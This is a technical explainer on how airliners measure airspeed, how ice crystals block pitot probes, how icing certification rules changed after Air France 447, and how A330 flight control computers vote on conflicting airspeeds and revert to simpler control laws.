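# Flight control law reversion and backup airspeed when air data becomes invalid

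## Air data and what the flight control computers do with it

Flight control law reversion is an automatic change, in an airliner whose controls run through computers, to simpler rules for moving the control surfaces. It follows a fault such as the loss of reliable air data, which are measurements of the air around the aircraft, chiefly airspeed, Mach number, pressure altitude and angle of attack. Backup airspeed is the substitute the aircraft then gives its pilots for the airspeed they have lost. The best-known case of such a reversion is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French civil aviation accident investigator BEA, found that ice crystals had probably obstructed the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, the flight controls changed to a less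 protected law, and the aircraft stalled and stayed stalled until it hit the sea.

### Speed from two pressures

An aircraft infers its speed through the air from two pressures. Static pressure is the pressure of the surrounding air, whether or not the aircraft is moving. Total pressure is static pressure plus the rise that occurs when the oncoming air is brought to rest. A pitot probe, a heated forward-facing tube, captures the total pressure, and small ports in the skin of the fuselage sense the static pressure. The pressure rise depends on the aircraft's motion relative to the air, not the ground. The FAA's *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the American regulator's handbook for pilots, notes that flying at 70 knots (nautical miles per hour) through still air produces the same rise as facing a 70-knot wind while stationary.

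At low speed the air hardly compresses, and the difference between the two pressures gives the speed directly:

V = √(2(Pt − Ps)/ρ)

Here Pt is total pressure, Ps static pressure and ρ the density of the air. Above about Mach 0.3, three tenths of the speed of sound, compression starts to matter. Embry-Riddle's *Airspeed Definitions & Measurement*, a university textbook chapter, gives the relation that holds from there up to the speed of sound. With the usual constants for air it reads:

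Pt/Ps = (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5

M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound. At Mach 0.8, a normal cruising speed for a jet, the term in brackets is 1.128 and the ratio is about 1.52, so the pitot probe senses a pressure 52 percent above that of the surrounding air. At Mach 0.3, the ratio is only 1.06. An onboard computer inverts the formula to calculate the Mach number from the measured ratio, without a temperature measurement.

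Pilots mostly fly by calibrated airspeed (CAS), which is computed from total and static pressure and corrected for known measurement errors. Its scale assumes sea-level conditions, so it is a poor guide to the aircraft's actual speed. In BEA's example, an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 has a true airspeed of 461 knots and a CAS of 272 knots. CAS is more useful than true airspeed for handling the aircraft because the forces on the wing depend on the pressure of the oncoming air, which CAS measures almost directly.

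Static pressure is harder to measure accurately than total pressure. A pitot probe, which measures total pressure, works almost anywhere on the aircraft if it points into the flow and sits outside the slow layer of air along the skin. Haering (1995), in the NASA introduction *Airdata Measurement and Calibration*, rates the remaining error as usually negligible. Static pressure varies from place to place on the fuselage because the aircraft disturbs the air around it. Test crews find the error by towing a perforated cone on a long tube, typically about two wingspans behind the aircraft, and comparing the pressure there with the pressure at the static ports. The airliner's computers then subtract this error in flight.

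That correction depends on the Mach number, which itself comes from the pitot probe. A fault in the pitot pressure therefore leaks into quantities that seem to have nothing to do with it. BEA worked through what happens on an A330-200 if icing lowers the measured total pressure until the computed Mach number falls from 0.8 to 0.3:

| Quantity | True value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
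| Calibrated airspeed | 272 kt | 97 kt |
| Altitude | 35,000 ft | about 34,700 ft |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 kt | 182 kt |
| Wind | 30 kt headwind | 249 kt tailwind |

The static ports and the thermometer work correctly throughout this example. The computed temperature is wrong because the aircraft also brings the air at the thermometer nearly to rest, which warms it, and the computer needs the Mach number to subtract that warming. The computed wind is wrong because it is the difference between ground speed and true airspeed.

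### Lift, stall and load factor

Airspeed matters because lift depends on it. The lift equation, which Benson explains in NASA's beginner's guide to aerodynamics, is:

L = ½ρV²S·CL

S is the area of the wing, V the true airspeed, and CL the lift coefficient, a number that gathers up the effects of the wing's shape and its inclination to the air. The inclination is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. (It is not the same as the pitch of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft can sink steeply with its nose up, and its angle of attack is then very large.)

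Raising the angle of attack raises the lift coefficient until the wing reaches a critical angle, past which the coefficient falls and the wing is stalled. The airfoil in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's illustration stalls at about 16°. The usable angle is much smaller for an airliner at cruising altitude, because near the speed of sound the compressed air begins to shake the airframe, which is called buffet, well before the angle reaches its low-speed limit. Airbus therefore gave the A330's stall warning a threshold that is roughly constant below Mach 0.3, declines steadily up to about Mach 0.75 and then drops faster. This makes an angle of attack reading hard to interpret without the Mach number.

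In steady level flight lift equals weight, so the wing needs a higher angle of attack at lower speed. At half the speed, it needs four times the lift coefficient. According to BEA, one extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots in cruise, but only 5 knots during take-off or approach. At Mach 0.8 the A330 cruises about 1.5° below the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, a margin of around 40 knots. This margin is hard to monitor with an airspeed reading that may be wrong by more than 100 knots.

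Manoeuvres narrow it further. Load factor is lift divided by weight, expressed in g: 1 g in level flight, and 2 g in a level turn banked at 60°. With n for load factor and W for weight, the lift equation becomes:

nW = ½ρV²S·CL

At 2 g the wing reaches its critical angle at about 1.4 times its stalling speed in level flight. Stalling speed therefore varies with weight and load factor, while the critical angle does not. The same equation can also be used to compute airspeed without a pitot probe if weight, load factor, air density and angle of attack are known, because speed is then the only unknown. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* describes a backup of this general kind, which uses other sensors when every pitot tube gives false information.

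The range of speeds at which an aircraft can fly narrows from both ends as it climbs. As the static pressure falls, the wing needs more speed or a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight, so the lowest Mach number for level flight rises. The upper limit is a maximum operating speed, which on the A330 is set by the strength and stiffness of the structure. Engineers call the region between such limits the flight envelope.

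### Three channels

Airliners carry several probes to guard against the failure of one. The A330, whose arrangement is representative of Airbus practice, has three pitot probes and six static pressure sensors. Electronic modules convert the pressures into electrical signals for three air data references (ADRs), which calculate airspeed, altitude and related values. The captain's probes supply ADR 1, the first officer's probes supply ADR 2, and a standby set supplies ADR 3. A separate computer controls the heating for each set.

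Sensors on the fuselage send the angle of attack to the three ADRs. The common type is a vane, which Haering compares to a small weather vane. It swings into line with the local airflow, and a transducer measures its angle. Manufacturers usually mount these sensors on the side of the fuselage ahead of the wing, where the air is already rising to meet the wing, so the reading needs its own correction. A vane also needs enough airflow to align it, so the A330's logic treats all the angle-of-attack values as invalid when all three computed airspeeds are below 60 knots.

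Each ADR shares a box with an inertial reference, a separate module that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to determine the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) and its speed over the ground. The inertial reference needs no probe in the airstream. Ground speed can substitute for airspeed only if the wind is known, and the aircraft normally calculates the wind from airspeed.

The pilots also have a standby instrument that takes its pressures directly from the air lines rather than through an ADR. It protects them against a computer fault, but it doesn't add a fourth measurement because it uses the same probes as ADR 3. The three channels have independent wiring and calculations, but their pitot probes are all exposed to the same air, so a single atmospheric condition can affect all three.

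### Who uses the numbers

Pilots read CAS from a moving vertical scale on their main displays, with markers for various limit speeds. The A330 gives them angle of attack only indirectly, through the stall warning and some of the markers on the speed scale.

The autopilot, the autothrust (which sets engine power to hold a speed) and the flight director (which draws steering cues on the display) also depend on air data. On the A330, two computers perform all three functions, and they need at least two ADRs and two inertial references that they have judged valid. Airbus likewise states that on its aircraft without a recent modification, at least two independent airspeed sources must agree, so losing two ADRs makes the autopilot unavailable. Engine management, the ground proximity warning, the transponder, and the slats and flaps also use the computed speeds.

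The flight control computers make the most demanding use of air data. *Flight Control Laws*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, explains that in older aircraft, cables and hydraulic valves link the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, and nothing in that linkage prevents a stall or excessive speed. A fly-by-wire aircraft has an electrical signal and a computer between the controls and the surfaces. The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers, which use the movement of the pilot's sidestick to calculate where each surface should go. The rules for this calculation are called the flight control law.

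The flight control computers first need airspeed to work out how far to move the control surfaces. In normal flight, a given push or pull on the A330's sidestick commands the same load factor at any speed. But the force a control surface produces grows roughly with the square of CAS, so the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose, has to move much further on approach than in cruise for the same result. The computers adjust for this by changing their gains, the multipliers between what the pilot asks for and how far the surface moves. Hartley, Siaulys and Maciejowski (2016), in *A longitudinal flight control law to accommodate sensor loss*, describe gains that vary with airspeed, mass and centre of gravity as standard in commercial aircraft. They add that if several sensors fail at once and these values are lost, the pilot must fall back on another law or, at worst,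 command the surfaces directly.

Suppose a computer on the iced-up A330 in the table scaled its commands using only the square of CAS, and accepted the false reading of 97 knots when the correct figure was 272. It would treat the elevator as nearly eight times less effective than it was and move it nearly eight times too far. Real control laws are more elaborate and check their inputs before using them, but the error would be in the same direction.

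The second use is envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, angle of attack, attitude or load factor. On the A330, holding the sidestick fully back gives the largest angle of attack the computers allow, which is below the stall. Full sideways deflection gives at most 67° of bank, and the computers limit pitch to 30° nose-up and 15° nose-down. Above the maximum operating speed, they add a nose-up command. The attitude limits can use inertial data, but the speed and angle-of-attack limits require air data.

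Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft need the same measurements but let the pilot override the flight limits. On the 777, the controls grow heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it. When its computers lose information they need, the aircraft reverts from normal mode to secondary mode, which uses simplified calculations and has no autopilot or envelope protection.

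Airbus divides its control laws into three main levels. In normal law, sidestick movements command load factor and roll rate, and all protections are active. Alternate law keeps the load-factor command in pitch but loses some protections, and which ones are lost depends on the fault. In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the sidestick, and there are no protections.

With three channels, the computers can compare the airspeeds and discard one that differs from the other two. This works only while most of the sources are right. If one has been discarded and the remaining two disagree, the comparison shows that at least one is wrong but not which. Three probes that ice up together may also give matching false speeds. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a computer should do when it cannot tell which measurement is true. It can stop using airspeed, but this removes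 the protections that depend on it when the pilots are least sure of their speed. If it instead keeps using an airspeed that may be false, it may move the elevator by the wrong amount or enforce a flight limit at the wrong point.

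## How probes fail together: ice crystals, blockages and the certification rules

The electric heaters in an A330's pitot probes run throughout the flight, and BEA found no malfunction in the computers that controlled them on Air France 447. The heaters were probably working as designed, in a cloud that held more ice than they could melt.

### How crystals block a heated tube

Aircraft icing usually comes from supercooled water droplets, which stay liquid below 0 °C and freeze onto whatever they strike. Ice crystals are already solid, so they bounce off the fuselage and the outside of the probe without leaving visible ice. But they enter the probe's tube because its mouth faces straight into the airflow.

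In light concentrations of ice crystals, the probe's heater melts them and the water runs out through small drain holes. According to BEA, when crystals arrive faster than the probe can melt and drain them, they build up inside the tube and form a barrier. The sensor behind it no longer receives the full pressure of the oncoming air, so the measured total pressure falls towards static pressure. Once the aircraft reaches thinner cloud, the heater clears the barrier and the reading recovers, generally after one or two minutes.

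The direction of the error depends on the drain holes. When the mouth is blocked but the holes are open, the pressure inside the tube leaks away until it matches the air outside, and the airspeed reading collapses. If ice sealed the holes too, the tube would trap its pressure, and the reading would drift up in a climb and down in a descent, whatever the aircraft's real speed.

*Proposed Special Condition SC-F-62 Flight Instrument External Probes*, from the European regulator EASA, explains why heaters can fail to keep probes clear of ice crystals. Pitot probes collect crystals very efficiently, and melting them can take more energy than the older icing rules led designers to provide. As a rough calculation, an airliner at a true airspeed of 461 knots moves 237 metres every second. In a cloud with 4 grams of ice per cubic metre, about a tenth of a gram of ice per second reaches each square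 centimetre of the probe's opening. Warming that ice from −54 °C and melting it takes about 40 watts per square centimetre, on top of the heat that the cold airstream carries away from the metal.

The concentration of ice or water can also be higher at the probe than in the surrounding cloud. Air bends around the nose of the aircraft, and heavier particles don't follow it exactly, so they collect in some places along the fuselage. According to EASA, the concentration of liquid water at a badly placed probe is several times that in undisturbed air.

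Most of these events happen at high altitude. BEA says partial blockage can occur above 30,000 feet, and EASA knew of airspeed fluctuations and losses at altitudes up to 45,000 feet and temperatures down to −70 °C. Investigators suspected ice crystals because supercooled droplets do not survive at such temperatures.

### From one false pressure to a false wind

In BEA's example of an A330-200 at 35,000 feet (see the table in the previous section), icing lowers the computed Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3. The pitot tube has to be almost completely blocked for this to happen. Static pressure at that height is about 238 hectopascals. The oncoming air adds about 125 hectopascals at Mach 0.8 but only about 15 at Mach 0.3, so the blockage has removed almost nine tenths of the measured pressure rise. Calibrated airspeed depends only on this rise, and it drops from 272 knots to 97.

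The false Mach number then spreads through the computer's other calculations. Altitude is the first to suffer. The static ports of an A330-200 read slightly high in cruise, and at a false Mach 0.3 the computer subtracts too little of that error, which makes the aircraft seem lower than it is. The error is 300 to 350 feet on ADR 1 and ADR 2 but only about 80 feet on ADR 3, whose static ports are elsewhere on the fuselage. Because the altitude appears to drop suddenly, the vertical speed display is briefly wrong too. (On the longer A330-300 the correction in cruise is negligible, so this symptom hardly arises.)

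Temperature comes next. To remove the warming of the air at the thermometer, the computer uses:

T = Tt/(1 + 0.2M²)

T is the outside temperature and Tt is the measured temperature, both in kelvin. The thermometer correctly reads about 247 K. Dividing this by 1.128, the correct factor for Mach 0.8, gives an outside temperature of −54 °C. Dividing it by 1.018, the factor for Mach 0.3, gives about −31 °C.

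The speed of sound rises with temperature, so the computer now overestimates that as well. To get true airspeed, it multiplies Mach 0.3 by a speed of sound of 607 knots instead of Mach 0.8 by 576 knots, and gets 182 knots instead of 461. The aircraft's actual ground speed is 431 knots because it is flying into a 30-knot headwind. The computer calculates the wind by subtracting 182 from 431, and gets a tailwind of 249 knots. As the probe clears, all these values move back toward the correct ones.

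A crew that doubts its airspeed cannot check it against the temperature or wind from the same ADR, since one blocked tube has corrupted all three. If the displayed wind changes from a headwind to a 249-knot tailwind within seconds, that is still a useful clue that the data is wrong, because real wind does not change that much so quickly.

### Three probes in one cloud

Carrying three probes protects well against faults that strike one probe at a time. If each probe failed independently once in 10,000 flights, for example because its heater burnt out, all three would fail on the same flight only once in a trillion flights. But if once in 100,000 flights the aircraft also met a cloud that blocked every probe, total failure would be ten million times as frequent, and a fourth probe of the same design would hardly help. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several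 redundant sources wrong at the same time.

The older American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) addressed one shared cause of failure by requiring duplicate pitot tubes to be far enough apart that a single bird could not damage both. Spacing does not protect against ice crystals, because all the probes on an aircraft's nose fly through the same cloud.

Between February 2005 and March 2009, according to BEA, ten operators of A330s and A340s told Airbus about 16 incidents in cruise in which water or ice had possibly obstructed at least two probes. Nine occurred in 2008 and three in early 2009, an increase that Airbus could not explain. The stall warning sounded briefly in six of the 16. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed. It kept classifying the failure as "major" on the grounds that crews had a procedure and training for it, so the argument for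 safety by then depended on the pilots rather than on having three probes. That classification did not oblige Airbus to notify the regulator of each case.

Ice can cause false readings from several probes without entering any of them. Airbus's safety magazine, *Safety first* (2018), describes an A320 that had stood overnight in snow in northern Europe. The ground crew de-iced the wings and tail but not the fuselage, and ridges of ice remained on the lower nose, where they disturbed the air just ahead of the probes. ADR 3 read up to 40 knots low from the start of the take-off roll, and ADR 1 up to 35 knots low from the moment the nose lifted. At lift-off the aircraft reverted to alternate law and lost autothrust, and twelve seconds later the flight directors and autopilot became unavailable. The crew compared the displayed speeds with ground speed, switched off ADR 1 and ADR 3, and flew back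 using ADR 2.

Investigators estimated the true speed afterwards by feeding the recorded pitch and sidestick movements into an aerodynamic model of the A320. The size of the errors therefore depends on that model, but the disagreement between the two channels was recorded directly. Airbus reviewed six years of similar events and found that most occurred on the first flight of the day. Snow melting on a heated windshield can also run down and refreeze into ridges. All but one of the reported cases involved the A320 family, but Airbus would not rule out the same effect on the A350 and A380, whose probes have a different design. Those probes may resist clogging better, but they still need undisturbed air.

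Covers left on the probes also block all of them before the aircraft has moved, as they did on an A330 that took off from Brisbane in 2018. Insects can nest in the tubes of a parked aircraft, and heavy rain can overwhelm the drains, a problem the A320 family had at low altitude. For a pilot, the important difference from ice crystals is that a cover or a nest does not clear after two minutes.

### What probes had to withstand before 2009

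For decades, the American icing requirement for airspeed systems was a single sentence calling for a heated pitot tube or equivalent protection against malfunction due to icing. It was still in the 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. Regulators judged this protection using Appendix C, a description of icing clouds in use since 1964 that covers only supercooled liquid droplets. Angle-of-attack sensors had no icing rule of their own. For these, regulators relied on a general requirement that equipment work in all foreseeable conditions, and again used Appendix C to decide which conditions were foreseeable.

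Airbus went well beyond this minimum. BEA describes ten wind tunnel tests that Airbus devised for Appendix C. The heater ran on 106 volts instead of 115, which cuts its power by about 15 percent if its resistance stays the same. The testers multiplied the water concentration by between 1.5 and 2 to allow for the effect of the fuselage, then doubled the result as a margin. From 1995 Airbus also had its own specification for ice crystals, mixtures of crystals and supercooled water, and rain. This specification and a French military standard brought the total to 26 tests.

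Airbus knew about ice crystals, and its probes had passed tests with them, but the tests did not fully match conditions in flight. The specification assumed crystals 1 millimetre across, a size that BEA calls hypothetical. The current rules, which draw on measurements near storm cores, put the typical size at 0.05 to 0.2 millimetres. No wind tunnel could reproduce every condition a crew might meet. When a tunnel could not reach the required airspeed, testers raised the concentration of water or ice in proportion, so that the same mass reached the probe. Certification authorities accept this method, but the crystals may behave differently inside the tube even when the amount of ice is the same.

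This knowledge accumulated slowly, as the history of the A330's probes shows. In August 2001 the French regulator ordered airlines to replace the original Goodrich 0851GR probe after airspeed readings fluctuated or were lost, which it attributed mostly to ice crystals or water. Airlines could choose between a newer Goodrich model and the Thales C16195AA. In September 2007 Airbus recommended replacing the Thales probe with a later version, the C16195BA, which it said performed better in severe icing, but it removed that claim from its bulletin in November 2008. In February 2009 Thales tested both versions in conditions harsher than the specification and found the later one better, with the caveat that the wind tunnel could not reproduce every condition. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, EASA told the French regulator that the situation did not justify a mandatory change of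 probes.

### The ice crystal envelope

The FAA replaced the one-sentence requirement with *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase*, a rule published on 4 November 2014 that took effect two months later. Pitot probes must now keep working in ice crystals and in mixed-phase cloud, which contains both crystals and supercooled water. A new section, 25.1324, applies the same requirement to angle-of-attack sensors. Appendix D to Part 33, the engine regulations, defines the ice-crystal and mixed-phase conditions.

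Appendix D describes deep convective clouds, the tall storm clouds in which warm, moist air rises from near the surface. It defines their water content by assuming that air at 90 percent relative humidity rises from sea level and cools, and its vapour condenses. The rule takes 65 percent of the resulting water as the average over a standard cloud 17.4 nautical miles long. The exact limits are in charts of altitude, temperature and water content. For example, air that starts at 25 °C carries about 18 grams of vapour per kilogram. By 35,000 feet nearly all of this has turned to ice, and a cubic metre of the cloudy air weighs about 0.36 kilograms, so it holds roughly 6.4 grams of ice. Sixty-five percent of that is about 4 grams per cubic metre, the figure used for the heater above. An airliner at 461 knots crosses the standard cloud in just over two minutes, about as long as the blockages usually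 last.

The envelope extends to −60 °C, and most of the water in it is solid:

| Air temperature | Length of cloud | Supercooled liquid water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −20 °C | up to 50 nautical miles | up to 1.0 g/m³ |
| 0 to −20 °C | unlimited | up to 0.5 g/m³ |
| below −20 °C | any | none |

Probes must also cope with heavy rain below 10,000 feet. The Code of Federal Regulations specifies 6 grams per cubic metre over 3 nautical miles and 15 grams over half a mile. The FAA does not count this as an icing condition, but it is concerned that water left in a badly drained probe after take-off may freeze as the aircraft climbs.

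The FAA first proposed a separate, narrower table of ice crystal conditions for pitot probes. Airbus, Boeing and the industry's trade associations objected that the table left out known pitot icing events, and EASA objected too. The FAA then adopted the engine envelope, Appendix D, for probes. Some of the same companies also wanted the envelope enlarged to cover recent events. The FAA refused, saying that most of the recent airspeed anomalies had happened within Appendix D's altitudes and temperatures and that it knew of only one at or just beyond the edge. It conceded that nobody had measured the ice content of the air during these events.

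That concession weakens the argument a good deal, because the quantity of ice is what overwhelms a probe's heater. An event can fall well within the envelope's range of altitude and temperature and still involve more ice than the envelope allows. EASA's new rules for large aircraft, CS-25, contain an equivalent envelope called Appendix P. But EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2015/008/R* (2015) says that probes had malfunctioned in higher ice concentrations than Appendix P contains, and that the envelope had been developed mainly for engines. EASA therefore added harsher conditions for probes to its compliance guidance, AMC 25.1324. The American rule has no equivalent conditions.

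The two authorities also differ over which sensors to cover. EASA's CS 25.1324 covers all the external probes that feed the flight instruments, while the FAA's section with the same number covers only angle of attack sensors. When the sensor maker Goodrich asked whether temperature probes counted as part of the airspeed system, because true airspeed depends on them, the FAA said they did not. EASA also requires an alert when a probe heater stops working properly. It had learned that a heater's resistance could drift far enough to leave the probe unprotected without triggering the aircraft's low-current detector. The FAA declined to add this requirement, partly because a general rule already requires warnings of unsafe conditions.

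Both envelopes began largely as theory, supported by the history of engine failures and some earlier research flights. One purpose of HAIC (High Altitude Ice Crystals), a European research project, was to test them against real storms. The *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes a plan to sample the cores of deep convective clouds from aircraft, using instruments accurate to better than 10 percent. Researchers would then calculate the 99th percentile of total water content, the level that only one measurement in a hundred exceeds, for different distances flown. Distance matters because a probe can clog within seconds, and the ice concentration over a short stretch of cloud can be far higher than the average over 17.4 miles.

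Laboratory testing has also improved, though more slowly than the rules. Airbus told the FAA during the rulemaking that no facility could reproduce the full range of Appendix D, and the FAA accepted that tests at sea-level pressure might be too lenient. In 2016 the European standards body EUROCAE published *Ice and Rain Minimum Qualification Standards for Pitot and Pitot-Static Probes*, which gives manufacturers a common set of tests. The catalogue publisher GlobalSpec lists the standard's classes by cruising altitude, with the highest for aircraft that cruise above 42,000 feet. According to the standard, a probe's position on a particular aircraft may require a higher class or different test conditions.

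### What the crystals do to engines

The same crystals can form ice in parts of a jet engine that are too warm for ordinary icing. They bounce off the cold surfaces at the front and travel into the compressor, where the air is above freezing. Some melt and wet the metal. More crystals stick to the wet surface and cool it until ice forms. That ice can disturb the airflow, or break away and damage the blades or put out the flame in the combustor. The Engine Icing Working Group (2019), an industry body, identifies three significant quantities: the fraction of ice that has melted, the total water content, and the wet-bulb temperature. The wet-bulb temperature is the temperature to which evaporation cools a wet surface, and it can be at freezing point when the surrounding air is several degrees warmer.

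The FAA had already acted on reports that both engines of Beechjet 400A business jets had flamed out at high altitude, apparently in ice crystals. Under the 2014 rule, turbojets, turbofans and turboprops must operate acceptably throughout the Appendix D envelope at every flight power setting, including descent idle. Manufacturers may show this by test, analysis or both. Honeywell wanted the FAA to withdraw the envelope until test facilities could reproduce its conditions. The FAA kept it but allowed manufacturers to compare a new engine with older ones whose behaviour in real events was known.

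Goodrich suggested that crews might detect the crystals and leave. The FAA rejected this for engines because damage could occur before crews could react. Airbus and the FAA also disagreed about what to infer from the fuselage thermometer, which sometimes ices up and misreads shortly before an engine loses power. Airbus pointed out that almost half of the engine events had occurred within 10 nautical miles of such a misreading, and most of those within 4. It inferred that short, dense clouds were the most dangerous and that Appendix D was too severe for long ones. The FAA answered that thermometers had misread in only some of the events, and that by the time one did, icing inside the engine was often far advanced. On that reading, the distance was short because the warning came late, so it is weak evidence about the length of the cloud.

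### Which aircraft the rules bind

The ice crystal requirements apply to new transport aircraft of every size, and to new turbojet, turbofan and turboprop engines. The 60,000-pound weight limit in the American rule applies only to the requirements for freezing drizzle and freezing rain, which had caused accidents mainly in smaller aircraft. EASA's proposed special condition would extend the same ice crystal envelope to probes on aircraft certified under its rules for small aeroplanes.

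Neither authority made the rules retroactive. The FAA argued that new standards are meant to make future designs safer, and that it normally corrects a danger in existing aircraft with an airworthiness directive, an order that applies to a particular type. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023) states that an amendment applies to certification applications received after it takes effect.

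The American envelope has not changed since 2014. In January 2026, *Appendix D to Part 33* of the Code of Federal Regulations still defined water content in the same words. Recent changes have been to the guidance on how to comply. EASA added advice on icing of the air data probes inside engines, which an EASA paper lists as a difference from American practice. The FAA has since published similar guidance in *Turbine Engine and Airframe Sensor Icing Compliance*, a circular on temperature and pressure sensors in engine inlets. An airliner designed before the rules can still fly with probes that met only Appendix C and any tests its manufacturer chose to add, unless a directive or a large enough redesign brings it under the newer standard.

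## How the computers vote on airspeed and reject a source

The A330's computers can detect a blocked pitot probe only by comparing the airspeeds from the three air data references (ADRs) with one another and with their values a moment earlier.

### The rules on the A330

Each of the three primary flight control computers receives all three airspeeds and reduces them to one, the voted airspeed. BEA describes the logic in its final report on Air France 447. ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication* (2011), the Australian accident investigator's report on a similar but harmless event, adds some of the timings. Together they give four rules:

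1. While all three speeds are valid, use the median, which is the middle value.
2. If one speed differs from the median by more than a set threshold for a set time, reject it and use the mean of the other two.
3. If those two then differ by too much, reject both and change to alternate 2, a version of alternate law with few protections.
4. Separately, change to alternate 2 whenever the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. After ten seconds, compare the voted airspeed with its value before the fall. If the difference is less than 50 knots, return to normal law. Otherwise stay in alternate 2.

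Using the median keeps one bad reading from distorting the airspeed. If two ADRs give 272 knots and the third gives 97, the mean is 214 but the median is still 272. Rule 4 covers a failure that comparison misses, in which several speeds drop together. Losing 30 knots in a second, the rule's threshold, takes a deceleration of more than 1.5 g. That is far more than the aircraft produces by itself, so only a faulty measurement or a violent gust is likely to trigger the rule.

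A reversion under rule 4 is provisional for its first ten seconds. One under rule 3 is latched, so it stays in force after the fault clears. According to Airbus' *A330 FCOM Bulletin No. 810/1* (2004), a notice to crews that a pilot transcribed on an internet forum, the latched reversion lasts until someone resets the computers on the ground with the hydraulics off.

### Four failures worked through

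BEA and the ATSB give no figures for the thresholds in rules 2 and 3, so the cases below assume 20 knots for both. The true speed stays at 272 knots, and the readings are those after the probes have iced up.

| Readings (kt) | Median | If they fall within a second or two | If they fall over several minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272, 272, 97 | 272 | Normal law; one source rejected | Normal law; one source rejected |
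| 272, 150, 97 | 150 | Alternate 2 by rule 4 | Alternate 2 by rule 3, after a delay |
| 97, 97, 97 | 97 | Alternate 2 by rule 4 | Normal law, using 97 kt |
| 272, 150, 150 | 150 | Alternate 2 by rule 4 | Normal law, using 150 kt |

When one probe is blocked, the computers reject its low reading, so the voted airspeed does not change and the aircraft stays in normal law. According to Airbus' bulletin, the crew receives no caution, although one airspeed display is wrong and the aircraft loses its highest category of automatic landing. A second blockage can then take the aircraft out of normal law, because the voted airspeed is now the mean of the two remaining readings. If one of them drops by more than 60 knots in a second, the mean drops by more than 30 knots and rule 4 applies.

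When two probes are blocked by different amounts and their readings fall suddenly, the median drops from 272 knots to 150, which triggers rule 4 at once. A slow fall is worse. If the two false readings sink steadily towards 150 and 97 knots, the correct reading is 20 knots from the median when they reach 252 and 243, and the computers reject the correct reading first. They then use the mean of the two false readings until those differ by 20 knots, at 226 and 206. When rule 3 applies, the voted airspeed is already down to 216 knots, which is 56 too low. The time needed to confirm each disagreement would make the error larger.

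If all three speeds fall together, rules 2 and 3 cannot detect the failure because no source differs from the others. Only rule 4 can. If the ice clears within ten seconds, normal law returns. BEA examined 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s. The reversion was temporary in one, and in the other 12 the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. The ten-second test is also rather coarse, because a voted airspeed that had recovered only to 230 knots would pass it while still 42 knots too low.

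In the last case, two false speeds agree with each other and outvote the correct one. A sudden fall in both speeds still triggers rule 4, because the median falls with them. If they fall slowly, the computers reject the only working source and treat the other two as healthy.

On Air France 447, the median airspeed fell less than two seconds after the first of the three speeds did. The speed from ADR 2 fell first, at 2:10:03.5 at the earliest, but one low speed could not move the median. The speed from ADR 1 then fell for less than a second, between 2:10:04 and 2:10:05. With two of the three speeds low, the flight controls went to alternate 2. ADR 1's speed fell again at about 2:10:08 and ADR 3's at 2:10:14, so two speeds were again low when the ten seconds ran out, and the reversion became permanent. BEA had worked out part of this in its first interim report, in July 2009, from maintenance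 messages that the aircraft had sent by satellite. The messages showed that the computers still counted all three ADRs as valid when rule 4 applied, so the voted value was the median. The message that reports a disagreement under rule 3 came only at 2:12.

### Separate monitoring in the guidance computers

The two computers that run the autopilot, autothrust and flight director separately compare the airspeed, Mach number and altitude from the three ADRs, instead of using the voted airspeed. Like the flight control computers, they reject one outlier without any loss of function. If the remaining two ADRs disagree, the computers switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director.

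BEA explains that once two ADRs have agreed for about a second, the flight director's steering bars reappear automatically. The autopilot and autothrust also become available, but a pilot has to press a button to engage them. The flight controls, however, may stay in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

The ATSB's case shows both systems at work. On 28 October 2009 a Jetstar A330 was flying through cloud at 39,000 feet south of Guam:

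| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:37:17 | The captain's airspeed begins to fall from about 250 kt to about 50 kt |
| 15:37:19 | Autopilot 2, autothrust and both flight directors disconnect |
| 15:37:21 | The flight controls revert to alternate law |
| 15:37:22 | The captain's airspeed returns to normal |
| 15:37:24 | Both flight directors come back |
| 15:37:35 | The crew re-engages autopilot 2 |
| 15:38:15 | Autopilot 2 disconnects again |
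| 15:38:24 | The crew engages autopilot 1 |

The second disconnection happened because the guidance computer for autopilot 2 had latched its rejection of one ADR, excluding it for the rest of the flight. That computer had been in command when the trouble began. The rejected ADR was probably ADR 1, which was reading correctly again within five seconds. When the other two ADRs disagreed for about two seconds, the computer no longer had two sources that agreed. The other guidance computer had not been in command, so it had not latched a rejection. It still had two good sources, and autopilot 1 worked.

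The ATSB could not fully reconstruct what happened in the flight control system. For alternate law to persist, the voted airspeed must have been at least 50 knots low at about 15:37:31, nine seconds after the captain's airspeed had recovered. The standby airspeed was probably one of those that were wrong, but the investigators could not tell which other airspeed was affected then. The flight recorders had stored only the captain's airspeed.

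Restoring functions when two speeds agree is convenient after a brief blockage, but the speeds can agree and still be wrong. In seven of BEA's 13 cases, the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event, and in two of those seven, the speeds that allowed this were consistent but wrong. In two cases, the autothrust never disconnected, and engine fan speed varied between 48 and 100 percent.

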